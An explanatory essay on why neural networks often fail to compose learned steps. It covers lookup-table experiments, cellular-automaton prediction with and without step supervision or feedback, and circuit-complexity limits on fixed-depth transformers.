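# Compositional generalisation in learned models and the effect of feeding outputs back as inputs

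## What does it mean for a model to compose steps it has learned?

Compositional generalisation is the ability to solve new problems by combining operations one has learned separately or in other combinations. People do it all the time: someone who can double a number and can subtract three needs no lesson in doing one after the other. Neural networks, the trained programs behind present-day AI, often fail at it, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about when they can succeed. The argument is still live. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, observe that language models can solve superhuman tasks and remain unreliable at this. (A harness is a program around a language model that splits a task, makes the model calls and passes results between them.)

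A step is one operation that a model can learn separately, such as recalling one fact or updating a grid once by a fixed rule. If f and g are two steps, applying f to an input x and then g to the result gives their composite, g(f(x)). A composite task is any task whose answer comes from applying several steps in order. Often the same step repeats, and fⁿ(x) means f applied n times. For example, a weather model that advances the atmosphere by six hours computes f⁴⁰(x) when it runs forty times to reach day ten.

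### One pass through a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple curve or cut-off, and passes the result on. One run from the first layer to the last is called a forward pass. An ordinary network has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass contains a fixed number of operations in sequence, however hard the question.

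Training sets the network's weights by gradient descent. A program gives the network an input, compares its output with the correct one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for thousands or millions of input-output pairs. Because the error depends only on the outputs, any weights that give the correct outputs on the training pairs are acceptable, whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to f or g.

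A language model is a network that takes in a text and gives probabilities for the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that happens inside the network without being written out.

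### Two tables on two-bit strings

There are four strings of two bits. Let f and g be lookup tables, arbitrary lists that give one output for each input:

| x | f(x) | g(x) | g(f(x)) | composite pair in training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 | no |
| 01 | 11 | 10 | 01 | yes |
| 10 | 00 | 00 | 11 | yes |
| 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 | no |

Since f sends 00 to 01 and g sends 01 to 10, g(f(00)) is 10. In direct prediction, a model receives 00 and the instruction "f, then g" and outputs 10 without first outputting 01. In iterated prediction, it receives 00 and outputs 01, then receives 01 as its next input and outputs 10. Applying f repeatedly from 00 gives 00, 01, 11, 10, 00. A sequence of states like this is called a rollout.

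Suppose we train a model on both tables in full, but on the composite only for the inputs 01 and 10, and it gets every training question right. It may have stored a third table with two entries, or it may run f and then g. Its answers on 01 and 10 are the same either way. On 00, a model that runs f and then g outputs 10, while a model that stored the third table has no entry to look up.

Withholding two inputs instead of one prevents a model from reliably answering by elimination, a shortcut that reaches the right answer without carrying out the steps. Both tables are one-to-one, so their composite is too. If only one input were withheld, the model could answer with the one string not yet used. With two withheld, elimination leaves two strings, and the model would have an even chance of guessing the right one.

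### Fifty thousand small networks

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, ran this test with the eight three-bit strings, which allow 8! = 40,320 one-to-one tables. The team drew eight tables at random, which gives 64 composites of two tables in order (a table may follow itself). They trained 50,000 small recurrent networks, which read a prompt one character at a time and carry an internal state from each character to the next. Each network first saw a million examples from single tables, then a million more from a mix of single tables and composites. The team withheld two of the eight inputs for every composite, which gives 128 test questions.

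Most networks learned the single tables, and also learned the composites on inputs seen in training. On the 128 unseen questions they averaged 19.6%. About 2% of the networks scored above 80%, and 0.75% above 90%. Networks whose training prompts had no consistent link between a composite's name and its tables averaged 4.6%. The typical network trained with that link had therefore learned something that helped on unseen questions, but not the procedure for composing the tables.

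These networks have the capacity to compose, but training on input-output pairs alone seldom produces weights that do. In a separate experiment, the team designed an internal code of 29 units, with slots for the current table, the next table, the input and so on, and trained a network's state directly to follow it. The network then practised only single tables, yet it answered 96% of single and composite questions correctly without having seen a composite. When training uses only input-output pairs, success seems close to luck. The team ran 1,000 new training runs from starting weights that had once led to perfect generalisation, and the spread of scores was about the same as in 1,000 runs from one of the worst starts, so the random order of examples is the likely cause of the variation.

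Even the 2% figure is generous. Each prompt named its composite by two letters, so that "gc" meant table g and then table c. Liška and colleagues renamed the composites, consistently but arbitrarily, so that "db" might now stand for a and then h, and trained 5,000 more networks. The spread of scores stayed about the same. The successful networks had evidently not read "gc" as two instructions; each pair of letters was one label to memorise. Nor did they seem to build on the single tables. When the team skipped the single-table lessons and trained on composites only, the share of networks above 90% went up, to 5.55%. (Later versions of the test withhold whole compositions, as in *Transcoding compositionally* (2019), or chain up to ten operations, as in *The Neural Data Router* (2021).)

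### Phrase books and "jump"

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988) argued that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. An English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily understand only one of these sentences, because they could learn any entry without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that mental representations have parts that the mind can rearrange, and that a neural network, whose representations need not have such parts, is the wrong account of the mind at the level of these representations.

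Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the claim with SCAN, a benchmark of 20,910 commands, such as "jump around right", each paired with a sequence of actions. Whether recurrent networks seemed to compose depended on how the commands were split between training and testing. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. When the test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was 20.8%. When training showed "jump" only by itself, alongside every kind of "walk", "run" and "look" command, the best network got 1.2% of the composed "jump" commands right. The best score on the same test with "turn left" was 90.3%, apparently because the left-turn action also occurs in many other training commands.

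All of these tests measure behaviour, but strictly speaking the 1988 challenge was to explain why a mind is systematic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes an imaginary language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind that stores these sentences as a list behaves perfectly systematically, but nothing about a list explains why it holds all four and not three. The same is true of a model that has memorised the whole g(f(x)) column of the two-bit table. The linguist's principle of compositionality does not rule out such a model either. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) points out that treating every expression as a single part with its own meaning formally satisfies the principle.

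Goodale and Mascarenhas hold that networks have still not met the challenge. They found that a network Lake and Baroni offered as an answer in 2023 behaves unsystematically on many problems of the kind it was trained on. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that large language models show more compositionality than earlier networks and that their gap with humans is smaller than ever. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since much of the criticism is about explanation, while the 2025 paper's claims are about performance.

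### What splitting a task supplies

If a network does not combine steps by itself, the obvious remedy is to split the task for it. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) cites an example in which a model that writes out intermediate calculations adds eight-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, compared with about 35% for a model that does not. It is less obvious why splitting the task can help so much, because it changes several things at once.

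Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more computation, because each extra token brings another forward pass through all the layers, as the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) notes. This can help even when the tokens mean nothing. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave a small language model a list of digit strings and asked whether any three of them sum to zero, digit by digit, modulo 10. With a row of dots between question and answer, the model reached 100%; without the dots, it failed. But the model needed special training data to learn to use the dots, including written-out sums of pairs, so extra computation alone did not explain the result. Recent commercial models provide a cleaner test because they were not trained specifically to use filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens before the answer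 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts.

Splitting also allows step supervision, which means training on the correct intermediate results as well as the final answer. In the two-bit example, the network would then be corrected for a wrong f(00) as well as for a wrong g(f(00)). *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) comes close to isolating the effect of this supervision. A small network trained on pairs of four-digit numbers and their products got under 1% right, and a larger one did no better. The task is hard because each output digit depends on many earlier products. For column k, let ĉₖ be the sum of all digit products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry from the column before. The output digit is then ĉₖ mod 10, and the next carry is ĉₖ divided by 10, rounded down. When the team also trained the network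 so that a linear readout of its internal state predicted ĉₖ, accuracy rose to 99%. The network did not write out its intermediate steps, so it had no extra tokens and no earlier results to read back.

Supervising every step does not always help, and whether it does seems to depend on the training target. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tests a looped network, which applies the same layers repeatedly to its own internal state before giving an output, on deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. Information can travel only one link in each pass. When training scored the network's answer after every pass, accuracy on harder cases stayed near 75% however wide the network was, but when training scored only the last pass, accuracy rose with width to 87%. The network scored after every pass had learned to guess early. It got 65–70% of the twelve-link cases right after a single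 pass, which it cannot have done by following the path. Better training can also remove the need for step supervision. *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018) revisits an image-matching task on which earlier networks did no better than chance without a hint about the intermediate stage, and reduces the error to 1% with better training and no hint.

The last thing splitting supplies is a clean restatement of the intermediate result. Inside a network, f(00) is a list of numbers lying somewhere near the list that usually stands for 01. Writing "01" and reading it back removes the small deviations. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, tested this with a looped network that computes a web of sums, differences and products modulo 23, going one level deeper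 with each loop. In both versions, training checked at each loop only the values that the network could have computed by then. One version passed its raw internal state to the next loop. The other converted the state to discrete symbols and encoded those afresh. Training used webs of up to 32 values and testing went up to 128. The raw version slowly got worse as the webs grew, and the version with symbols held up much better. The loops and the supervision were the same, so the restatement gets the credit. (Near-perfect scores took one more ingredient, practice at repairing values that the researchers had corrupted on purpose.)

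The eight-digit addition experiment changes all of these things at once. The model with written working runs more forward passes, trains on correct intermediate digits, and reads its own digits back as clean symbols. Its 99% score shows that the combination works, but not which part mattered. In their main theorem, Wies and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, that some tasks no efficient algorithm can learn from input-output pairs become learnable when the correct sub-results follow the input in training. There too, the network gets extra positions to compute at, a target for each, and a discrete value to read back, so the theorem doesn't separate their effects either.

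### Knowing the steps and combining them

A model can get a composite question wrong for different reasons, and the two-bit tables show how to tell them apart. Asking for f(00) and g(01) separately tests whether the model knows the steps. Asking for f(00), then for g of the model's answer, tests whether it can apply the steps in sequence when led through them, which a harness can do automatically. Asking for g(f(00)) without help tests whether it combines them unprompted. The same checks apply to a two-hop question, which takes two facts to answer, such as "Where was the author of this novel born?"

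Most of the networks in the 2018 lookup-table study had learned the steps. They also had some of the benefits of splitting the task, because Liška and colleagues trained them to write the intermediate string before the final one and fed each written character back as input. Results were about the same when the networks did not have to write the intermediate string. The networks seem to have lacked any connection between the label "gc" and the tables g and c, which they had already learned.

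Much larger models can show a similar gap. In *OMEGA* (2025), language models practised pairs of mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score). They often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed to carry this over to problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five sub-problems helped a lot if the model had already seen worked two-part chains. It did nothing if the model had seen none, even though the model could solve the parts. In earlier work, however, reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had, and nobody has fully explained the difference. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) suggests that models may lack the ability to recognise that a problem is a composition and then match each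 skill to its place in the sequence.

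## Does a network that fails several steps ahead succeed one step at a time?

Cellular automata test this question more cleanly than language tasks do, because researchers know the exact rule for each step and can check every state. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each by the same fixed rule applied to the cells around it. Networks that cannot predict these grids several steps ahead can usually learn to predict a single step, and in direct comparisons, taking the steps one by one works better. The reason networks fail at several steps differs between experiments. In some, the network has enough layers for every step, but training does not find the right weights. In others, training supplies every intermediate state, but the network has too few layers to compute all the steps.

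### The rule and its reach

In the Game of Life, which John Conway introduced in 1970, each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A cell with exactly three live neighbours will be alive at the next step, a cell with exactly two keeps its present state, and every other cell will be dead. If the only live cells on a board are three adjacent cells in a row, the middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while the cells at the ends have one each and die. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come alive, so the row becomes a column, which turns back into a row at the following step.

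A cell's next state depends on the 3 × 3 block of cells centred on it. Its state after two steps depends on the next states of those nine cells, each of which depends on its own 3 × 3 block. Together these blocks cover 5 × 5 = 25 cells. Three steps involve 7 × 7 = 49 cells, and n steps involve (2n + 1)². The number of possible input patterns is therefore 2⁹ = 512 for one step, about 34 million for two and about 560 trillion for three. The one-step rule reduces to 18 cases, because only the cell's own state and the number of live neighbours matter. The two-step rule has no obvious summary of that kind.

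*LifeGPT* (Berkovich and Buehler, 2024) describes a common conjecture that most cellular automata are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method can predict them perfectly with less work than running them. If that holds for Life, a network that predicts the board three steps ahead has to do about three steps' worth of work internally. Particular boards are easier, and a network could correctly predict the row of three cells two steps ahead by copying its input.

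The step itself takes very little work. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, set the weights of a tiny network by hand so that it follows the rule. Let N be the number of live neighbours, and let c be 1 if the cell is alive and 0 if it is dead. The first layer computes two numbers for each cell:

a = max(0, N + 0.1c − 3)

b = max(0, N + c − 2)

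The second layer outputs max(0, b − 10a). For a dead cell with three live neighbours, a is 0 and b is 1, so the output is 1. For a live cell with three live neighbours, a is 0.1 and b is 2, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. With four or more live neighbours, a is at least 1, and subtracting 10a makes the output 0. The output is exactly 0 or 1 in all 18 cases, so it can be fed directly into another copy of the same two layers.

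Springer and Kenyon added a last layer that pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1, which makes training easier. Their minimal network for n steps has 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 weights, or 25 weights for one step and 71 for three. With the hand-set weights it predicts n steps perfectly, so the open question is whether training finds weights that also solve the task.

### Training on the last board only

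Springer and Kenyon trained such networks from random starting weights. Each training example paired a random 32 × 32 board with the board n steps later and left out the boards in between. The team trained 64 networks for each setting, with a million examples per network, and counted a run as a success only if the network's predictions were perfect. They tried one to five steps, and widened the networks to as many as 24 times the minimal number of filters. (A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position on the grid.)

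The minimal network learned a single step in three of 64 runs (about 4.7%). No minimal network learned two steps or more. To succeed in over half the runs, a network needed three times the minimal number of filters for one step and four times for two. For three, four or five steps, even 24 times was too few. The number of weights grows faster than the number of filters, because every filter connects to all the filters in the layer before it. A three-step network with 24 times the filters has about 25,000 weights, compared with 71 in the minimal version.

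Strangely, among the widest networks, those trained on three and five steps succeeded about equally often, and those trained on four succeeded more often. Springer and Kenyon suggest that the cause could be noise, a quirk of the training boards, or difficulty levelling off after two steps. Noise seems plausible with 64 runs per setting. The evidence for a sharp rise in difficulty from two steps to three is much stronger than the evidence for any ordering of tasks with three or more steps.

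Springer and Kenyon never fed a network's output back to it, so their experiment shows that direct prediction fails but not that iterated prediction succeeds. However, a network that predicts one step perfectly on every board can predict any number of steps if a program rounds its output to 0s and 1s and feeds it back in. More than half of the one-step networks with triple width could have done this. Running a three-layer network three times applies nine layers, compared with seven in the direct three-step network, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the difference.

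The low one-step score seems to depend a lot on the details of the set-up. Springer and Kenyon took the starting weights of a successful minimal network, flipped the sign of one, and trained again. About 20% of these new runs failed. Training on boards with 35% live cells raised the minimal network's success rate to 14%.

### Feedback without intermediate targets

If a single step is easy to learn but several steps together are hard, one possible remedy is to build the repetition into the network and still train it only on the final board. Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) tried this in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* with a two-layer network of 23 weights. For several steps, they either fed one network's output back into itself, which made it a very small looped network, or chained separate copies, each with its own 23 weights.

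They ran each setting 100 times, with ten optimisers (variants of gradient descent) and two activation functions (the curve or cut-off in each layer). The training data were either a stream of random boards or a single board that they had designed to contain the most informative patterns. These are the success rates for one common choice, the Adam optimiser with a smooth activation function called tanh:

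| Training task | Random boards | Designed board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step | 89% | 96% |
| Two steps, one network fed into itself | 44% | 81% |
| Two steps, separate copies | 15% | 68% |
| Three or more steps, either version | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row hold for every optimiser and activation function that Bibin and Dereventsov tried.

The network fed its own output and the version with a separate copy for each step do the same amount of computation, learn from the same final boards, and seem to pass raw numbers between steps without rounding. Feedback in this form therefore supplies none of the three things that splitting a task can supply. The two versions differ only in that the self-fed network must use the same rule twice, so training has half as many weights to find. With tanh and random boards, this helped for six of the ten optimisers. The choice of training board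 mattered at least as much, since separate copies trained on the designed board beat the self-fed network trained on random boards.

Step supervision appears to make a much larger difference. Training the 23-weight network in the first row succeeded in 89% of runs with a target after each step, but the same network never learned three steps when the only target was the final board. Bibin and Dereventsov counted a run as successful only if the network got every cell right on 100 boards of 100 × 100 cells. A million random cells should include each of the 512 possible patterns many times, so a network that passes has almost certainly learned the exact rule. Rounding its output and feeding it back would then give the right board after any number of steps. They did not test this, but it follows from their one-step result.

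The missing rounding may have made training harder, but it cannot have made the task impossible. Bibin and Dereventsov also tested a version with the same cut-off at zero that Springer and Kenyon used. With hand-set weights, that version outputs exact 0s and 1s, which need no rounding, but training on boards three steps ahead did not find those weights either. These results apply to networks of the smallest possible size. Some of Springer and Kenyon's wider networks learned three and four steps from the final board alone, so extra width can partly make up for missing targets.

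The final board contains the necessary information. Elser (2020), in *Reconstructing cellular automata rules from observations at nonconsecutive times*, recovered an automaton's rule from just two states, the second several steps after the first. Elser worked with one-dimensional automata, in which the cells form a row, and treated the rule and all the states in between as unknowns. A solution must meet two conditions: every cell's value must agree with some rule, and that rule must be the same for every cell at every step. Elser's algorithm starts from random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly, using the smallest changes that would satisfy each condition, until it reaches values that satisfy both. On Rule 30, a chaotic automaton whose cells each depend on three cells, it found a solution in all 100 runs from a 30-cell state and the state five steps later. The method also worked when each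 cell depended on six others, where there are too many possible rules to try one by one.

Elser's algorithm had no intermediate targets, but it built in two strong assumptions: that the same rule applies throughout, and that every value ends up as 0 or 1. Its success suggests that step supervision helps gradient descent mainly by making the right weights easier to find. Elser also points out that Springer and Kenyon's networks could learn different weights for each step, so a network that predicts two steps correctly need not contain the one-step rule in a form that a researcher could read from its weights.

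Training can also withhold only some of the intermediate targets. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trains networks on one-dimensional automata with a training signal that skips every cell whose input matches one of a few hidden patterns. A wrong value in a skipped cell leads to wrong values in visible cells from the next step onwards, and training can correct those. The paper concludes that networks can learn the hidden part of the rule this way. A target that arrives one step late, among many that arrive on time, is evidently much more useful than a single target at the end.

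### Intermediate targets in a single pass

With step supervision, a network can practise on all the intermediate states and still produce its answer in one forward pass, without feedback. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) compared this with other kinds of training. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, lets each position draw on information from other positions at every layer.

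Burtsev's automata are rows of 20 cells. Each cell's next value depends on five cells, its value two steps ahead on nine, three steps ahead on 13, and four steps ahead on 17. A rule has 32 entries, so there are about 4.3 billion possible rules. Burtsev trained the transformers on 950,000 sequences with randomly chosen rules and tested them on 100,000 sequences whose rules did not occur in training. In most versions the network had to infer the rule from ten successive states. Ten is about enough, since Burtsev estimated that between six and seven states would reveal all the entries, and accuracy levelled off after eight.

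A four-layer network trained only to predict the next state got 96% of the cells right, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Networks trained to predict a later state directly got 80% for the state two steps ahead, and less than 75% for three and four steps. (Burtsev numbers these horizons from zero, so a "look-ahead" of one means two steps ahead.) Per-cell accuracy overstates how often a network gets a whole state right. With 96% of cells right and errors spread evenly, a network gets fewer than half of the 20-cell states completely right.

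Burtsev then varied what the four-layer network practised:

| Training task | Two steps ahead | Three and four steps ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the one target state | 0.80 | below 0.75 |
| Predict the next four states together | 0.95 | about 0.75 |
| Predict the target state and the rule | 0.91 | about 0.85 |
| Predict the target state, with the rule given | nearly 1 | about 0.75 |

Training the network to predict the next four states together supervises each step without feeding outputs back as inputs. This raised accuracy two steps ahead from 0.80 to 0.95 but hardly helped beyond that. Giving the network the rule made its next-state predictions nearly perfect too, which suggests that most one-step errors in the other versions came from inferring the rule rather than applying it. Yet this network's accuracy also fell to about 0.75 at three steps, when it had to apply the rule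 three times in one pass.

Burtsev considered whether the network failed because it had nowhere to keep the intermediate states or because it had too few layers to compute them one after another. The network trained on four states together has positions set aside for each of those states, so lack of room is an unlikely cause. Burtsev therefore trained versions of it with different numbers of layers. Accurate prediction took two layers for one step ahead, four for two steps, seven for three and ten for four. Because the training task stayed the same, the improvement must come from the extra computation that more layers allow. Theorists have also proved limits on what a fixed number of layers can compute. The ten-layer network never rewrote an intermediate state as clean 0s and 1s for a later layer to read, so such rewriting is not essential over four steps.

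These results fit with the Game of Life experiments. Springer and Kenyon gave their networks two layers per step but no intermediate targets, and training usually failed. Burtsev's four-layer network had intermediate targets but too few layers, and it also failed. A network that predicts several steps directly seems to need both enough layers and intermediate targets, or else much more width.

The network trained to predict the rule reached about 0.85 at three and four steps with only four layers, beating the network that was given the rule. This row of the table is harder to explain, because if four layers are too few for three steps, predicting the rule should not help. Burtsev suggests that inferring the rule leads the network to build a more useful internal representation of it. Some of the gain may also come from partial shortcuts, since a score per cell can rise without the network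 carrying out all three steps.

Burtsev also tested iteration, feeding each predicted state back in as part of the next input. At two, three and four steps, all four kinds of network did better this way than by direct prediction. The comparison is cleanest for the network trained on four states together, because the same weights, trained with the same step supervision, can produce the later states either way. Iterating adds another pass through all four layers for each step and turns each predicted state into exact 0s and 1s. Burtsev's experiment does not separate those two benefits, but the results with deeper networks suggest that the added computation accounts for much of the gain.

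When the networks predicted ten further states one step at a time, the network that was given the rule did best. The networks trained to predict four states together or to predict the rule did nearly as well, and the one trained only on the next state was clearly the worst. Training to predict further ahead had made the single step more accurate, which improved predictions made one step at a time.

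### Feeding boards back in

LifeGPT, the transformer that Berkovich and Buehler trained on the Game of Life, shows how far a model can be run on its own outputs when its single-step predictions are nearly perfect. It has 12 layers and learned from 10,000 pairs of boards, each a random 32 × 32 board and its successor. It received each board as a string of digits, with nothing to indicate which cells were neighbours or that opposite edges were joined. Springer and Kenyon's networks, by contrast, had the 3 × 3 neighbourhood built in.

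The network's accuracy depended heavily on how varied the training boards were. When about half the cells were alive in every training board, the network predicted fewer than 80% of cells correctly on some sparser boards, where between 10% and 30% of cells were alive. Training on boards of every density almost removed the problem.

Berkovich and Buehler then fed the network's predicted boards back to it for up to 250 steps, starting from ten test boards. Seven of the ten rollouts contained no wrong cell. The other three began to fail with one wrong cell in two cases and two wrong cells in the same board in the third, and the errors spread until the predicted board bore little relation to the true one. One of these rollouts began with the r-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells that evolves in a complicated way for many steps, and went wrong in the fifth state. Writing out each board as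 digits cannot repair a wrong cell, because it enters the next input as a clear 0 or 1. The failures tended to occur on boards that were empty apart from small clusters near the edges. Berkovich and Buehler conclude that the network approximates the rule extremely well but does not reproduce it exactly.

LifeGPT does not include a network trained to predict several steps directly, so it does not show how much iteration improves on direct prediction. It also does not isolate any one benefit of splitting the prediction into steps, because the network trains on single steps, runs another forward pass for every digit of every board, and outputs each board as clean symbols.

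Its successor, *AutomataGPT* (Berkovich, David and Buehler, 2026), is a transformer trained on 16 × 16 boards with 100 different rules and 10,000 starting boards for each. It receives a rule and a board and predicts the next board. On rules that did not occur in training, it got 197 of 200 boards (98.5%) completely right. Versions trained on two or ten rules did much worse. The network has not had the same long test as its predecessor, because Berkovich and colleagues did not feed the predicted boards back in and left long rollouts to future work.

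The team did run some inferred rules forward. Another version of AutomataGPT takes a board and its successor as input and outputs the rule as a table covering the 18 possible cases. The team took 20 tables that reproduced the successor perfectly and had an ordinary program apply each one repeatedly. Most of the rollouts went badly wrong at the next state, and by the tenth state most had settled at around half the cells correct. Only two of the 20 stayed correct throughout.

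The program applied the tables without error, so the mistakes must have been in the tables. A single board often lacks some of the 18 cases, so the network has no evidence for those entries. When the missing cases appear in later boards, the rollout fails. If k of the 18 cases occur in the starting board, 2¹⁸⁻ᵏ different tables produce the same successor. With 15 cases present, eight tables fit equally well, and only one is the true rule. Berkovich and colleagues therefore recommend training and testing on longer sequences, which leave fewer cases unseen.

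## Why can one pass through a network run out of steps?

A network can fail a composite task because no setting of its weights would solve it, or because training does not find a setting that would. The cellular automata experiments included both kinds of failure. Burtsev's four-layer transformers were too shallow to compute several steps, while Springer and Kenyon's networks were deep enough but training usually failed. Theorists have proved limits of both kinds. The limits on what a network can compute mostly concern inputs that grow without bound, and the best-known example depends on an unproved conjecture.

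### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists compare a forward pass to a Boolean circuit, which is a set of connected gates that each turn some bits into one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of them are. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates a signal can pass through on its way to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

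William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one forward pass. Roughly, each transformer layer takes weighted averages over all positions and then processes every position separately. The circuits that define TC⁰ can use majority gates, which can count, and a few layers of these gates can add up a long list of numbers. A circuit can therefore imitate each transformer layer with a fixed number of its own layers, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to transformers processing all positions in parallel, which is also what makes them practical to train at scale. They expect any equally parallel design to have similar limits.

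The theorem assumes that each number inside the network has at most a fixed multiple of log n bits (log₂ n is about 20 for a million tokens) and that the network's width grows no faster than some power of n. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. If instead every number has a constant number of bits and the network rounds after each operation, one pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. These results are only upper limits. Theorists suspect that TC⁰ contains problems that transformers of this kind cannot solve (*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, 2026).

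### Keeping track of five cups

Five cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a list of n rearranges them. Finding the final order by applying the instructions one at a time takes n steps. A faster method is to merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, doing all the merges in each round in parallel. This takes ten rounds for 1,024 instructions. But the number of rounds grows with log n, while TC⁰ allows only a fixed depth.

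Circuits whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows in proportion to log n define a class called NC¹, which includes all of TC⁰. Tracking the cups is in NC¹, and David Barrington proved in the 1980s that it is as hard as any problem in that class. His proof represents logical operations as rearrangements of the cups. Suppose a and b are two rearrangements, and a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ undo them. To compute "p AND q", the proof applies a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ in turn, but skips a and a⁻¹ if p is false, and skips b and b⁻¹ if q is false. If either is false, the remaining moves cancel and the cups end where they began. If both are true, and a and b are chosen well, the cups end in a different order.

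Nesting this trick handles AND gates that feed into other AND gates, and a fixed extra rearrangement handles NOT. Each level of gates makes the list of instructions about four times longer, so a circuit of depth c log₂ n becomes a list of about n²ᶜ instructions, which is polynomial in n. Five is the smallest number of cups for which the trick works at every level of nesting. With four or fewer, the nested rearrangements eventually all cancel, and the tracking problem is in TC⁰.

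If a fixed-depth transformer could track five cups through lists of any length, TC⁰ would therefore equal NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, but as of early December 2026 nobody seems to have proved it. Lower bounds for TC⁰ are very hard to find. In August, researchers still could not rule out that TC⁰ circuits can solve every problem in NEXP, a very large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

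Posts on the blog Computational Complexity, the latest of which is *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), report that two other famous questions were settled in 2026. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. In November, Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply instead of handling bits. Neither result settles whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. Computational Complexity explains that VP ≠ VNP does not imply even the corresponding statement about Boolean circuits. The refutation is still a reason for some caution about assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, because theorists had widely believed the exponential-time hypothesis too.

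### Two lookup tables and one layer

A different kind of limit needs no conjecture. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou considered a prompt that lists two tables, f and g, with n entries each, and asks for g(f(x)) for one input x. They proved that a single transformer layer with H attention heads, embeddings of d numbers and p bits per number cannot always answer correctly if

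H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

An attention head is the part of a layer that gathers information from other positions, and an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token. The proof starts from the fact that an arbitrary table g takes n log₂ n bits to write down. Within one layer, each head passes the final position a summary of g's entries containing at most d + 1 numbers. Because f(x) is not yet available within that layer, the heads cannot pick out the one entry of g that matters, and the summaries have to work for every possible f(x). If they hold too few bits, some answers must be wrong.

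If the shortfall is R = n log₂ n − H(d + 1)p, the layer's error rate on random tables and queries is at least R/(3n log₂ n). A layer with H = 8 heads, embeddings of d = 64 numbers and p = 16 bits of precision can pass on 8 × 65 × 16 = 8,320 bits. Tables of n = 1,000 entries need about 9,966 bits, so the layer gets at least 5.5% of questions wrong. For a layer the size of those in GPT-3, with 96 heads, 12,288-number embeddings and the same precision, the formula gives a minimum error rate above zero only when the tables have more than about 950,000 entries.

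A second layer could use f(x) to look up the right entry of g, so the bound does not apply to deeper networks. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu extended the idea by proving that, for any fixed L, a transformer with L layers in which each position reads only earlier ones needs a width that grows as a power of n to compose L functions in sequence. Their proof also relies on no unproven conjecture. It does not rule out that a very wide network could compose the functions, since the required width is within what the TC⁰ theorem allows.

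### Long inputs and short ones

None of these theorems shows that a large trained model must fail a short task. For any fixed input length there are finitely many inputs, and a shallow network that is wide enough could store all the answers. The TC⁰ result shows that no fixed number of layers is enough for every length, but it doesn't give the length at which a particular network fails. Merging instructions in pairs takes only seven rounds for 128 rearrangements, so a model with dozens of layers may have plenty of depth for them. (Such parallel shortcuts can also hide whether a network composes steps at all, as a later section explains.) If a large language model fails a question that chains two facts, the number of layers alone is unlikely to be the reason.

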